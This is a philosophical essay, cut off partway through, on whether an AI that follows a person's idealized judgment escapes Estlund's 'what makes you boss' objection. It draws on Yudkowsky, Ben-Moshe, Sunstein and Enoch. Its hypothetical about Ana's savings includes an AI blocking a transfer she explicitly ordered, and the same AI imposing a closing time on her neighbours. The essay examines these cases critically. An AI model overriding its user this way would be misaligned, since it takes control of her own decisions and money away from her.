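# Can an AI that follows a person's own idealized judgment answer Estlund's question "what makes you boss"?

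## Estlund's objection and the AI that acts on a person's better-informed judgment

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. Plato defended it, and John Stuart Mill defended a mild version in which educated citizens would cast extra votes. Most people today reject both, as does the American philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund grants that some citizens know better than the rest what a government should do, but he asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

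Some proposals for advanced AI appear to escape this question. In these proposals, the AI would act on what each person would judge if she had better information and had thought for longer. It would have more information than she does, but would use it only to work out a judgment that is in some sense already hers. If the judgment is her own, perhaps nobody else is bossing her. Whether that is right depends on what Estlund objects to and on what the AI does with the judgment.

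### Three steps to rule by the wise

In *Truth and Despotism*, the second chapter of his book, Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims. The truth tenet is that political decisions can be better or worse by standards that do not depend on any voting procedure. The knowledge tenet is that a relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do. The authority tenet is that this better knowledge justifies their having political authority over everyone else.

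Many democrats reject the truth tenet, but Estlund thinks rejecting it has unacceptable consequences. He needs truth only in a minimal sense, in which "this law is unjust" is true if the law is unjust. Anyone who denies even that must say that people who campaigned for civil rights laws were confused in thinking those laws better than the old ones. They must also say that democracy's only merit is its fair procedure. But tossing a coin between two candidates is also fair, since every citizen has the same zero chance of changing the result, and it costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, so Estlund concludes that part of democracy's value lies in some tendency to decide well, which requires that some decisions be better than others.

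He finds the knowledge tenet harder still to deny. The tenet is only that some people have better political judgment than others because of their upbringing, education and circumstances. It does not imply that anyone is infallible or innately superior, and people with unequal judgment can still owe one another equal respect. Citizens will probably never agree on who the wise are, and Estlund relies heavily on this later, but it does not help a democrat deny that the wise exist.

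Estlund therefore rejects the authority tenet. He calls the inference from "she would rule better" to "she is a legitimate or authoritative ruler" the expert/boss fallacy. Defenders of epistocracy often compare politics with medicine, where nobody would put the treatment to a vote. Estlund replies that patients do well to defer to doctors, but that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The doctor's skill is a good reason for the patient to consent, but it doesn't replace that consent.

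Estlund pressed the point in 2006 against the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics and that experts should have more say. In his contribution to the exchange at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Estlund asks what premise would give experts the right to rule. He rejects the premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If it were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct, and Catholics with enough power could settle that question without involving anyone else. He observes that the argument has the same form if "economists" replaces "Catholics".

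Estlund thinks the question "what makes you boss" can be answered. In *On Bosses*, a later post at Cato Unbound, he writes that it "is not meant to be rhetorical" and that some bosses are legitimate. But he considers "because I know best" a bad answer even when it is true, whether it comes from economists, the Pope or his own mother. Caplan disagreed in his reply at Cato Unbound, saying that an accurate "because I know best" seemed to him a good deal more satisfactory than an accurate "because there are more of us".

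Estlund, however, bases democratic authority on procedure, as in a jury trial, rather than on the majority's greater numbers. A properly conducted trial binds the jailer and the would-be vigilante even when the verdict is mistaken, partly because trials are much better than chance at separating the guilty from the innocent. He thinks a democratic law can bind in the same way, because of the kind of procedure that produced it. So to answer Estlund, an AI that claims a right to act has to explain the source of its power, and the quality of a particular decision is not enough.

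### The qualified acceptability requirement

Estlund holds that expertise is not enough to justify power over others, so he adds a moral condition. Roughly, nobody has legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. The 2006 posts call this general acceptability. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", though Estlund deliberately leaves the boundary vague. If someone objects to equal citizenship because he believes his race should rule the others, his objection carries no weight. But a view is not disqualified merely because it is false.

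The requirement applies to the experts' credentials. Even if the rulers really are wise, their claim to be wise must withstand every reasonable doubt, and Estlund conjectures that no such claim will. He asks the reader to imagine holding a mistaken religious view. If knowers should rule, then those with the true religion should rule over this reader, even though the reader sincerely and reasonably fails to see that they are knowers. Estlund says that even if the Pope has a direct line to God, it does not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

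Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is the hardest case for Estlund, who had discussed it earlier in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003). He concedes that a better-educated population will tend to govern itself better, and that no reasonable person need deny it, but not that the educated part of an unequally educated population will govern better than the whole. The educated might share a bias, related to class, race or something nobody has yet noticed, that cancels the benefit of their schooling. Estlund does not claim that they do, because his objection requires only that a citizen could reasonably suspect it.

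To explain why a false objection should be able to defeat a sound argument, Estlund considers a proposal to make Bible study compulsory. Suppose Christianity is true and supremely important, and the state may compel schools to teach whatever is true and supremely important. Then the state may make Bible study compulsory, whoever objects. Estlund accepts the logic but disputes the second premise. The claim that the state may use force to back any important truth is itself a moral claim, and people who care about truth have to ask whether it is true. This reply removes the other side's unfair advantage, but Estlund acknowledges that it does not prove his own requirement and shows only that the requirement competes on equal terms.

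A reader can therefore agree with Estlund that "I know best, therefore I rule" is a fallacy and still doubt his remedy. The inference needs a further premise, whatever one thinks about reasonable doubters. An AI that appeals to a person's own better judgment offers a new one, and its argument could in principle succeed even if Estlund's requirement is too strict.

Estlund presents the requirement as a necessary condition, and he leaves open whether a person's actual objection might also be enough to block coercion, however poor her reasons. In some matters it plainly is. If someone refuses sexual contact, for example, nobody may go ahead on the ground that the refusal was irrational. The requirement does not settle which other matters work like this.

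### Authority and legitimacy

Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy, which people conflate when they talk of "the right to rule." Authority is the moral power to place someone under a duty to obey, while legitimacy is the moral permissibility of coercing them. If a government's demand for taxes creates no duty to pay, it lacks authority in that matter, and if it would be wrong to jail those who refuse, it lacks legitimacy. The definitions, at least, allow a government to have one without the other.

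The distinction affects how widely the qualified acceptability requirement applies. Estlund's rough statement of the requirement covers both authority and coercive power, but in the following chapter he limits it to legitimacy and says that authority has a weaker counterpart. Viehoff notes the same limit in *Authority and Expertise* (2016). The counterpart is weaker because of what Estlund calls normative consent, the idea that refusing to accept someone's authority has no effect when the refusal would be wrong.

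Estlund also ties legitimacy closely to the state. He has in mind violence and imprisonment, and he counts fines only because people who don't pay them face one or the other. Software that declines to move someone's money does neither. Extending the word to cover it seems reasonable, though a little loose, since the owner is blocked against her will and hasn't agreed to it. The idea of the fallacy extends to software more easily, because Jason Brennan's definition of it doesn't mention a state. Brennan, who thinks that uninformed and irrational citizens should not be allowed to vote, defines it as the mistake of treating someone's expertise as enough by itself to give her power over other people, in a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*.

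### How much the argument rules out

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political theorist at Aarhus University, agrees that greater expertise does not by itself warrant authority, but he doubts that Estlund has shown it. In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), he first objects to the label "fallacy". If the authority tenet is one of the premises, the argument for epistocracy is valid, and its flaw is a false premise about what confers authority. This seems logically correct, but it does little to weaken Estlund's objection, because someone who says "I know best, so I rule" either leaves out the premise or relies on a false one.

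The larger complaint is that Estlund argues against Plato's tiny ruling elite without examining milder arrangements. For example, teachers' votes might count for more on schools and judges' votes for more on criminal justice, so that everyone would rule others on some questions and be ruled on the rest. Adults already govern children, and few people call that despotism.

Lippert-Rasmussen also replies to the argument from hidden bias that the educated might have some unnoticed prejudice, but so might the majority, which has at times been the more prejudiced of the two. He proposes that an objection should not count as qualified if the objector has to choose between two schemes and the objection applies equally to both. Estlund gives a partial answer in the book, arguing that unequal votes carry an extra burden of proof because, unlike equal votes, they place some citizens permanently beneath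 others. Lippert-Rasmussen is sceptical of that asymmetry, and a good part of their disagreement is about it.

Lippert-Rasmussen's most striking case is a country in which almost everyone is a Nazi. The few who are not Nazis know better, and the only people who deny this hold views that Estlund has already disqualified, so Estlund's requirement does not rule out rule by the few. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that this does not commit Estlund to endorsing such rule, because meeting the requirement is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. The case shows that the requirement blocks epistocracy only where the people who doubt that the few know better are reasonable. Estlund's argument keeps much of its force for ordinary disagreements among citizens, though the point about hidden bias weakens it there too.

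Lippert-Rasmussen's own reason for resisting the authority tenet is more practical. People may obstruct a decision that experts hand down but cooperate with one on which they were outvoted. The experts would then have worse options to choose from than the citizens, so the citizens could get a better result even if they chose less well. Unlike Estlund's argument, this one would hold even if everybody agreed on who the experts were.

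### The idealized self and the AI that follows it

The AI proposals start from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. The American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. He has decided on box A, yet there is a clear sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition.

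A person's actual self is who she is now, with her present beliefs and wishes. Her idealized self is who she would be with better information, clearer reasoning and more reflection. An idealization procedure is the set of rules for getting from the actual self to the idealized self, which specify what to add, what to remove and when to stop. An idealized-value AI acts on what people's idealized selves would judge, regardless of what their actual selves say.

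Fred's case needs very little idealization, since one fact changes his choice. Yudkowsky's full proposal goes much further, because he asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred while claiming that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The procedure also lets people develop together, since nobody forms their views in isolation.

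LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that first predicts what an idealized version of us would want and then looks for the desires on which humanity as a whole converges. "Coherent" refers to the second stage, in which the AI acts where people's idealized wishes agree. An AI that served one person could leave out that stage, and most of the argument about authority starts with this simpler AI.

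Yudkowsky saw that the idea invites abuse. He grades an extrapolation by its distance from the actual self. The person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation if someone explained it to her. She would need long education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious in retrospect, and she would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He thinks only short distances are safe among human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and says he still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

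Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to machines. In his view, a genie that warned Fred his wish was deadly, and then granted it because Fred insisted, would not be helping him. He thinks humans should show restraint because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for those people's own good. A machine might have neither fault. But Estlund's objection already grants that the expert is accurate and well-intentioned, so improving the machine does not answer it.

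One possible reply to the objection is that the AI carries out the person's own idealized judgment. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains that my knowing better cannot justify coercing you partly because you may not accept that I know better. A person's idealized self has no such doubt, since it has seen the evidence and reached the conclusion for itself. On this view, the AI's right to act comes from the person whose idealized judgment it carries out. Estlund gives some reason for caution. He notes that the young John Rawls listed "the real self" beside God and the state among the exalted sources of moral authority that he thought authoritarian. Estlund himself is milder about standards that people do not choose. He says that being bound by a standard differs from being under another's will, and that a standard is nobody's boss. But an AI that enforces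 the standard does something to somebody, so it is a different matter.

### Ana's savings

Suppose Ana wants to put all her savings of 200,000 into her brother's restaurant. She has a 30% chance of doubling the money and a 70% chance of losing it. On average she would end up with 120,000, so it is a bad investment in purely financial terms. It could still be rational, since she might knowingly accept the expected loss to give her brother his chance. The AI that manages her accounts predicts that her idealized self, who knows the odds and has thought hard about what losing the money would mean, would decide against it. For now, suppose the prediction is correct.

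When the AI only advises Ana, it tells her what it predicts and why, and then does as she says. This is like telling Fred to ask for box B. The AI claims no power over her and she has no duty to listen, so Estlund's question does not arise. Its expertise gives her a reason to reconsider, as a doctor's does.

The case is less clear when Ana is absent. She has talked about the restaurant but given no instruction, and her brother's deadline falls while she is trekking without a phone signal. The AI cannot avoid deciding, since letting the deadline pass also settles the matter. It keeps the money where it is. The AI has not overruled Ana, because she had not made a decision, but it has made the choice for her.

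In a case of refusal, Ana is at home, reads the AI's reasoning, says she still disagrees, and orders the transfer, but the AI blocks it. By Yudkowsky's measure, the extrapolation is no longer short, because Ana has had the explanation and has not been persuaded. This raises separate questions of legitimacy (whether the AI may stop her) and authority (whether she has a duty to accept the block or may go to the bank and move the money by hand). Estlund generally holds that knowing better does not justify taking charge of someone's personal choices. He allows in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that a large enough gap in competence might justify it, as it does with children, but Ana is an ordinary adult making a risky choice.

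In the last case, the restaurant opens on Ana's street, and the residents have to decide how late it may serve customers outdoors. The AI works out that Ana's idealized self would favour closing the terrace at ten, and it imposes that rule on the whole street. Even if this is the best rule, and Ana may have some reason to regard it as her own, the man next door would have liked the terrace open until midnight. The AI has not worked out what his idealized self would favour, so to him it is an expert that has appointed itself boss.

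## The case that the authority comes from the person herself

The man next door can fairly ask the AI what makes it boss. Ana's own position may be different, because the judgment that the AI acts on is supposed to be hers. If the AI's right to act therefore comes from her, it has self-sourced authority. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Estlund's objection bars people from ruling others on the ground that they know better.
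2. Each person has authority over her own life.
3. A person's idealized self is that same person.
4. The AI only carries out the judgment of her idealized self.
5. So nobody rules her on the ground of knowing better.

The first premise comes from Estlund, whose treatment of consent relies on something like the second. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, who writes about doctors and patients, defends the third, and Yudkowsky gives reasons for building an AI that would fit the fourth.

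The conclusion clears the AI of the expert/boss fallacy, but it leaves open whether the AI may block Ana's transfer and whether she has a duty to put up with the block. To establish both the permission and the duty, a defender has to combine the second and third premises. Ana has authority over her own life and her idealized self is Ana, so her idealized self's judgment has her authority.

### Ana compared with herself

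In Estlund's examples, the person who knows best and the person who has to obey are different people, like the Pope and the atheist. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, he applies his objection to private life as well as politics, so the AI's defender can't answer it by saying that Ana's savings are a private matter. The defender has to show that Ana herself is the one who knows better.

The second premise is fairly uncontroversial. Ana uses this authority whenever she tells her bank to move money or tells a surgeon not to operate. The weight Estlund gives to a patient's consent makes sense only if the patient already had authority over her own body.

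Authority that comes from the person herself also seems to give her more than democracy does. Estlund observes that we sometimes lazily describe the right against slavery as a right to be subject only to one's own will. He points out that such a right would rule out democracy too, since democratic citizens are mostly subject to the combined wills of other people. If the argument works, Ana is subject only to her own will, which no elected government can offer her.

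Estlund's complaint that unequal votes place some citizens beneath others is about what he calls invidious comparisons. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, he grants that a democratic majority also rules over the minority on each decision, but says that under epistocracy some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others."

An AI that follows idealized selves compares each person with her own idealized self, not with other people. Ana is less well informed today than she would be after a month of good advice and hard thought. The same is true of the economist across the street, the local judge and the people who built the AI, so no group ranks above another. Estlund's suspicion that the educated share a hidden bias also has less force here, because Ana's own values decide her case.

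This seems to me the best part of the argument, but the AI would overrule some people more often than others, because their wishes differ more from those of their idealized selves. If the difference correlated with schooling or income, the result could look rather like the arrangement Estlund rejects. It would still lack the feature he singles out, one citizen's standing power over another, but the people the AI overruled most often might not find that very reassuring.

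### A standard inside the person

The third premise needs more defence. Paternalists interfere because they think someone is making a mistake, and Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, starts by asking by what standard it is a mistake. He counts an act as paternalistic if it limits a person's liberty or interferes with her decisions, goes against or disregards her current values, and is for her own good. He then compares two medical cases.

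In one case, a doctor gives blood during an operation to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused it on religious grounds. The doctor relies on the prevailing view in society that such beliefs are mistaken. In the other, Mr. R., a 42-year-old married father of three, is paralysed from the neck down after falling from a horse and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to make decisions, he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had thought about just this sort of accident and told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern opposes the request, arguing that the trauma has cut Mr. R. off from his long-held values.

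Both the doctor and the intern would override a patient, but the doctor judges the patient by society's values, while the intern judges Mr. R. by Mr. R.'s own. Ben-Moshe calls the doctor's approach constitutive external paternalism and the intern's constitutive internal paternalism. In the internal kind, the standard consists of the judgments the person would make under suitable conditions, which replace the person's actual judgments.

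Ben-Moshe describes two versions of those conditions. A person's true self is a fairly stable and coherent core of judgments that she holds strongly, that are central to her other values, and that it is important for her to live by. The evidence for it lies mostly in her past, like Mr. R.'s remarks to his wife. Her ideal self is her present self with a fuller imaginative grasp of the options or with more coherent judgments. The evidence for it concerns her future. Mr. R. might ask to die as soon as possible and also say that he wants above all to see his son get married next year. He can't have both, and we can hope that a more coherent Mr. R. would see this. The two selves may agree, but they can also differ, since a person might give up even her deepest convictions after examining them more closely.

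An idealized-value AI follows something close to the ideal self, though it would draw on evidence about both the true self and the ideal self. Suppose Ana spent ten years paying off her father's debts and has often said that she would never again live without a reserve. Her history and what she has said are evidence about her true self. If she also tells the AI that she must be able to retire at sixty, and has not noticed that losing the 200,000 would make this impossible, that is evidence about her ideal self.

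Ben-Moshe argues that an idealized standard is still the person's own because the idealization is very modest. The ideal self is only the current self with more imagination or more coherence, and different people can keep quite different values under those conditions. I think this is a good reply, but its strength depends on the modesty. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what code this Fred would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the people he might become. As the procedure adds more, its answers may become more useful, but it becomes less obvious that they are Fred's. Ana's case is closer to the modest end.

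Ben-Moshe's main claim is that internal paternalism is easier to justify than external paternalism. Under internal paternalism, the intervention makes a person do what she would have chosen if she had deliberated correctly from the standpoint of her own ideal self. From that standpoint, the intervention only saves her from a mistake and does not impose outside values on her. Ben-Moshe does not infer from this that internal paternalism is generally justified.

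### When she resents being overruled

Ben-Moshe himself raises the objection that a patient given treatment she has refused may well resent it as an assault, even if some better version of herself would have wanted it. She may see no reason to mind having her ideal self's values imposed on her any less than a stranger's.

His answer depends on whether she could come to recognize the authority of her ideal self, and by what route. A blow to the head with a hammer might change her mind, but that would hardly count in the paternalist's favour. What counts is whether she could get there by deliberating from the judgments she holds now. If she could, Ben-Moshe calls the paternalism epistemic internal, and if she could not, or could do so only through some nonrational conversion, he calls it epistemic external. This distinction is separate from the earlier one about whose values set the standard,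 so there are four combinations. In Ana's case they would look like this:

| | Ana could accept the standard by deliberating | Ana could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Her idealized self sets the standard** | She would see, on reflection, that she cares more about a reserve than about the restaurant | Her idealized self would refuse to invest, but no reasoning that starts from her present views would bring her to agree |
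| **Someone else sets the standard** | The AI applies the bank's idea of prudence, and she would come round to it | The AI applies the bank's idea of prudence, and she never would |

Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easiest to justify in the top left case, where the person's own judgments set the standard and she is the one who could confirm it. He advises caution in the top right case, because she could no more recognize the values there as her own than she could the values of her society.

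He also argues that the ideal self would endorse deferring to the ideal self. He compares this with the philosopher John Davis's suggestion that when someone has two conflicting preferences, we should respect any third preference she has about how to settle the conflict. The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who writes down in advance which of her moods to trust has expressed such a preference, but the ideal self's endorsement of its own authority doesn't settle the conflict, since the actual self could endorse its own authority too. So most of the answer has to come from the other consideration, that the actual person could reach the ideal self's judgment by thinking.

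That condition restricts what the paternalist may do. A doctor who sincerely believes that Mr. R. could come to see things differently may decline to disconnect the ventilator, but she will not damage his ability to think it through, and would normally leave his reasoning alone. If Mr. R. talks his situation over for an extended period, gets past his first emotional reactions and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks the doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. Continuing to insist otherwise would be a mistake or "mere bluff". Until then, they should have to keep explaining to people who can hold them accountable why they think he could still change his mind.

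One might still say that Mr. R. is a competent adult and that this should settle the matter. John Stuart Mill thought that you may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Interfering with people who are not acting voluntarily and knowledgeably is soft paternalism. Interfering with people who are is hard paternalism, which most writers find much more difficult to accept. Ben-Moshe considers arguing that Mr. R. is misinformed about his values just as the man is about the bridge. He rejects the analogy, partly because an external paternalist could make the same claim about whatever values she favoured.

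Ben-Moshe proposes instead to widen the idea of soft paternalism to cover choices that are not fully a person's own, because they fall short of her ideal self's choices or do not come from deliberation. On this view, holding Mr. R. back could make him more autonomous. That would help the AI's defender, because respect for Ana's authority over her own life would then be a reason to overrule her. But it stretches the idea of soft paternalism a long way, since Mr. R. understands his condition and makes a clear request, and people ordinarily think that authority over one's own life includes making uncharacteristic choices. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that he has not specifically justified using internal paternalism in medicine or elsewhere, and that its risks may outweigh its benefits.

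### Why Yudkowsky would extrapolate people's wishes

The fourth premise is that the AI only carries out a judgment and adds none of its own. But an AI has to get its aims from somewhere, and the obvious alternative to the person's judgment is for the programmers to write in the values they think best. Yudkowsky rejects that alternative, mostly for reasons that count against letting the programmers become bosses.

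He starts by assuming that whoever happens to program the first superintelligence has no special moral privileges. The programmers are "ordinary shmucks" and don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He scorns people who would give an AI four great moral principles without asking what happens if the principles are wrong. Even a good list would leave things out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so an AI built around ten of them might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty, because liberty was not among the ten.

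He also wants to leave room for moral growth. When he wrote, many people could still remember when Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he expects some of today's normal practices to look just as bad later. Programmers who wrote the values of 2004 into an AI would lock those practices in. An extrapolation could in principle identify them as wrong in advance, because it would include what people would come to think. If people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody should act on such wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down.

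In his most interesting argument, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. Neither side would want the other's doctrine written into a superintelligence. So he asks what advice he would give them, and then takes it himself. Each side would tell the other to rely on what it would think if it knew more, and to include everyone else in the extrapolation. He hopes that people who accepted this would have less to fight over, though he admits he does not know whether they would agree in the end.

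Finally, he wants humankind to stay in charge of its own destiny. He counts it as an advantage that people would never hand their future to an "external god", even a kind one. As they became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, and in time their direct votes could take over.

These are good reasons to prefer extrapolation to a programmer's list, and they give the fourth premise some support. A person's own wishes also help shape the procedure, because Yudkowsky would have it count only the desires she would want counted. But a program can be called extrapolation without extrapolating anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could give that name to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. So the premise holds only if the AI actually tracks Ana, and Isaiah Berlin's worry about rulers who claim to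 speak for people's real selves applies to whoever decides that it does.

Yudkowsky's reasons also don't show that the authority comes from the person herself. He writes that his extrapolation "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He regards it as something humans built that reflects humanity in an odd but useful way. So he is arguing mainly about legitimacy and hardly at all about authority.

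He also wouldn't start with an AI like Ana's, though he thinks a separate extrapolation for each individual might be a sensible place to end up. If programmers started there, they would have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals' wishes interact, and nothing in the system could later correct those decisions. This objection has less force against Ana's AI, because it is much less powerful than the one he has in mind and a government could change the rules for it.

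### Better off, as judged by themselves

A milder version of the same idea has influenced public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended changing how choices are presented to steer people without removing any options. Their aim was to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden, in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), notes how carefully they specify that the judge is the person being nudged, not the official who designs the nudge.

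Sunstein (2017) defends the standard against Sugden in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* by comparing a nudge with a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination, and the device is better than she is at finding the way. Sunstein concedes that this is still paternalism, but about means and not ends. He intended the standard to limit what paternalists may aim at, not to defend against the charge of paternalism.

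Sunstein sorts the cases into three groups. In the simplest, people already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and forgets his medication, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna wants to join her university's retirement plan but never gets round to it, until the university enrols her automatically and leaves her free to opt out. Both are glad of the help. In another group, people struggle with self-control. Ted, for example, wishes he had never started smoking and quits after the government puts graphic images on the packets. Sugden accepts that the standard works in such cases but doubts that many people would admit to the problem. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue. He calls this a preliminary test, and he began the question by telling them that many people believe they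 have such an issue, which probably encouraged them to agree.

The remaining group also causes trouble for the self-sourced argument. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. Had she started out in the expensive plan, she would have liked that one just as much. Thomas has a serious illness and follows his doctor's advice on whether to have an operation, but he would have followed the opposite advice as willingly. Sunstein grants that the standard does not pick out one answer here. He would instead ask directly which outcome is better for people's welfare, or look at what informed people choose when they choose actively.

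In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the standard and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one. One reading covers only people who acknowledge a self-control problem. The other refers to latent preferences, the ones people would supposedly reveal if they made no errors. Sugden calls the idea of latent preferences "psychologically ungrounded" in a passage quoted in Jason Collins's blog post *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. One of Sunstein's own examples illustrates the difficulty. Gretchen knows what is in her food and has no bias to correct, yet she eats salad when the cafeteria puts it in front, eats richer meals when it doesn't, and enjoys both.

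If some people are like Mary and Gretchen, more information and clearer thinking will not always lead them to a single judgment. The AI would then have no judgment to carry out, and the fourth premise would fail, because whatever the AI did would be its own choice or its designers'. Luke and Edna plainly do have a settled judgment beneath their mistakes, so this problem limits the argument to questions on which a person's idealized self has a definite view.

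### Which of Ana's cases the argument fits

When the AI only advises Ana, the argument has no work to do, since she can ignore the AI as she could a GPS.

The argument is strongest when Ana is trekking and cannot be reached. The AI has to follow some standard, whether the bank's idea of prudence, the average customer's preferences or its prediction of Ana's own judgment. Only the last gives her authority over her own life any part in the decision. David Enoch raises a similar possibility in discussing medical patients. Following her predicted judgment may not even be paternalism by Ben-Moshe's definition, which requires acting against a person's current values or disregarding them. An AI that looks for Ana's values does neither, as long as she has not made up her mind. If she set off determined to invest but forgot to leave instructions, the AI would be acting against her present judgment,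 and the case would be much closer to a refusal.

It also matters that the AI kept the money where it was. Yudkowsky suggested that it should be easy for our distant future selves to stop us from doing something and much harder for them to push us into it, although he later decided that such rules did not belong in the system's starting design. An AI would need to be more confident in its prediction of what Ana's idealized self would approve to put 200,000 into a restaurant than to leave the savings alone.

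The argument helps much less when Ana reads the AI's reasoning and orders the transfer anyway. If she had mistaken the 30% chance of success for 70%, she would resemble the man on Mill's bridge, and telling her the odds would probably be enough. But she has seen the odds, so the remaining disagreement is about how much her brother's chance is worth, and the AI claims that she would settle it differently after more thought. Ben-Moshe's reasoning might support holding the transfer for a short time while she talks it over, especially if her brother had rung in tears an hour earlier. If she has thought it through and still wants to invest, the AI should accept, on his account, that her stated wish may be what she really values. The argument therefore supports a delay at most, and a permanent block would need some other justification.

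This argument doesn't apply to the terrace, because the second premise gives each person authority over her own life, and closing time on the street is part of the neighbours' lives as well. Rousseau tried to extend the idea to a whole people with his general will. But the argument was appealing in Ana's case because the AI compared her only with herself, and not with a different person such as the man next door.

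## The reply that a judgment she would make gives no one power over her

The self-sourced argument relies on a judgment that Ana has not made. She would decide against the restaurant if she thought for longer, but in the refusal case she has decided in favour of it. Philosophers have long disputed similar claims about hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. People usually appeal to it when they can't get actual consent. For example, doctors may justify giving an unconscious patient a blood transfusion by saying that she would agree if she were awake.

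David Enoch (*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, 2017) thinks such claims can sometimes make a moral difference, but not in the way the AI's defender needs when Ana refuses.

### Two worries about hypothetical consent

Consent is a power that people use. If Ana agrees to lend her neighbour her car, he may drive it, because owning a car includes the power to give that permission. If she has not agreed, she has not used that power, and it is hard to see why it should matter that she would have agreed. Hypothetical consent seems to be no substitute for actual consent. Enoch remarks that water that would have been there under other conditions does not help a thirsty person.

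The other worry is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The unconscious patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, fears death, and cares about people and projects she would lose by dying. Those already look like good reasons for the doctors to give her blood, even without considering what she would agree to.

Enoch turns this worry into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. His "normative upshot" is whatever hypothetical consent is supposed to bring about, such as permission to give the blood. The "underlying reasons" are whatever makes it true that the person would consent.

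1. The normative upshot holds in virtue of the hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the normative upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the normative upshot.

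This would be a problem for Ana's AI. Suppose it may block the transfer because her idealized self would accept the block, and her idealized self would accept it because the odds are poor and she needs a reserve. Then the AI may block the transfer because the odds are poor and she needs a reserve. That reason doesn't depend on Ana's judgment, and any prudent stranger could give it, so the AI would only be claiming that it knows best.

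Enoch considers several ways to resist. One is to claim that the patient would consent for no reason at all, but this is implausible, because we choose conditions like being awake or informed precisely because people in those conditions respond better to reasons. Another is to deny that the relation is transitive, which seems to him hard to accept without further explanation. A more modest reply is to treat hypothetical consent as evidence. Christians who ask what Jesus would do need not think that his doing something makes it right. An AI could likewise treat Ana's predicted judgment as evidence of what is good for her. But then it would have only expertise about her good, and the self-sourced argument was meant not to rely on that.

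Enoch himself accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that the conclusion follows. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. A substance's solubility in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures might make a substance soluble. If a biological process needs a soluble substance and any of those structures would do, then solubility explains the process better than the particular structure does, even though solubility depends on structure. Similarly, the patient might agree to the transfusion out of fear, love of life, blind obedience to doctors, duty to her family, or the wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may give her blood in roughly all and only the cases in which she would agree, whatever her reason, then her agreement matters in its own right. Actual consent works the same way, since a surgeon does not usually need to know why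 the patient said yes.

Whether this works depends on the hypothetical conditions. Enoch thinks it works well for Mill's man on the unsafe bridge, because we care only that he would turn back if he knew of the danger, not why. He is more doubtful about what someone would accept "had he been rational", since that may already be a question about what reasons there are to accept it. He makes an exception for a thin notion of rationality, on which a rational person just chooses effective means to her own ends.

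An idealization procedure usually contains conditions of both sorts. The AI might ask what Ana would do if she knew that the restaurant's landlord was about to sell the building. That resembles the bridge case, and any reason she might have for changing her mind would count. But the AI might instead ask what she would do if she gave financial security its proper weight. Whoever decided what weight is proper has already settled the answer, and attributing it to Ana doesn't change that. This is less of a problem for Ben-Moshe's modest idealization than for Yudkowsky's longer extrapolations.

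### The needle and the blood

So far, Enoch has shown only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it sometimes does, he compares five patients who need a transfusion. Two are conscious and refuse, one on religious grounds, as a Christian Scientist, and the other because he is anxious about needles. Two are unconscious but would refuse if they were awake, one for each of those reasons. The last is unconscious and would happily agree.

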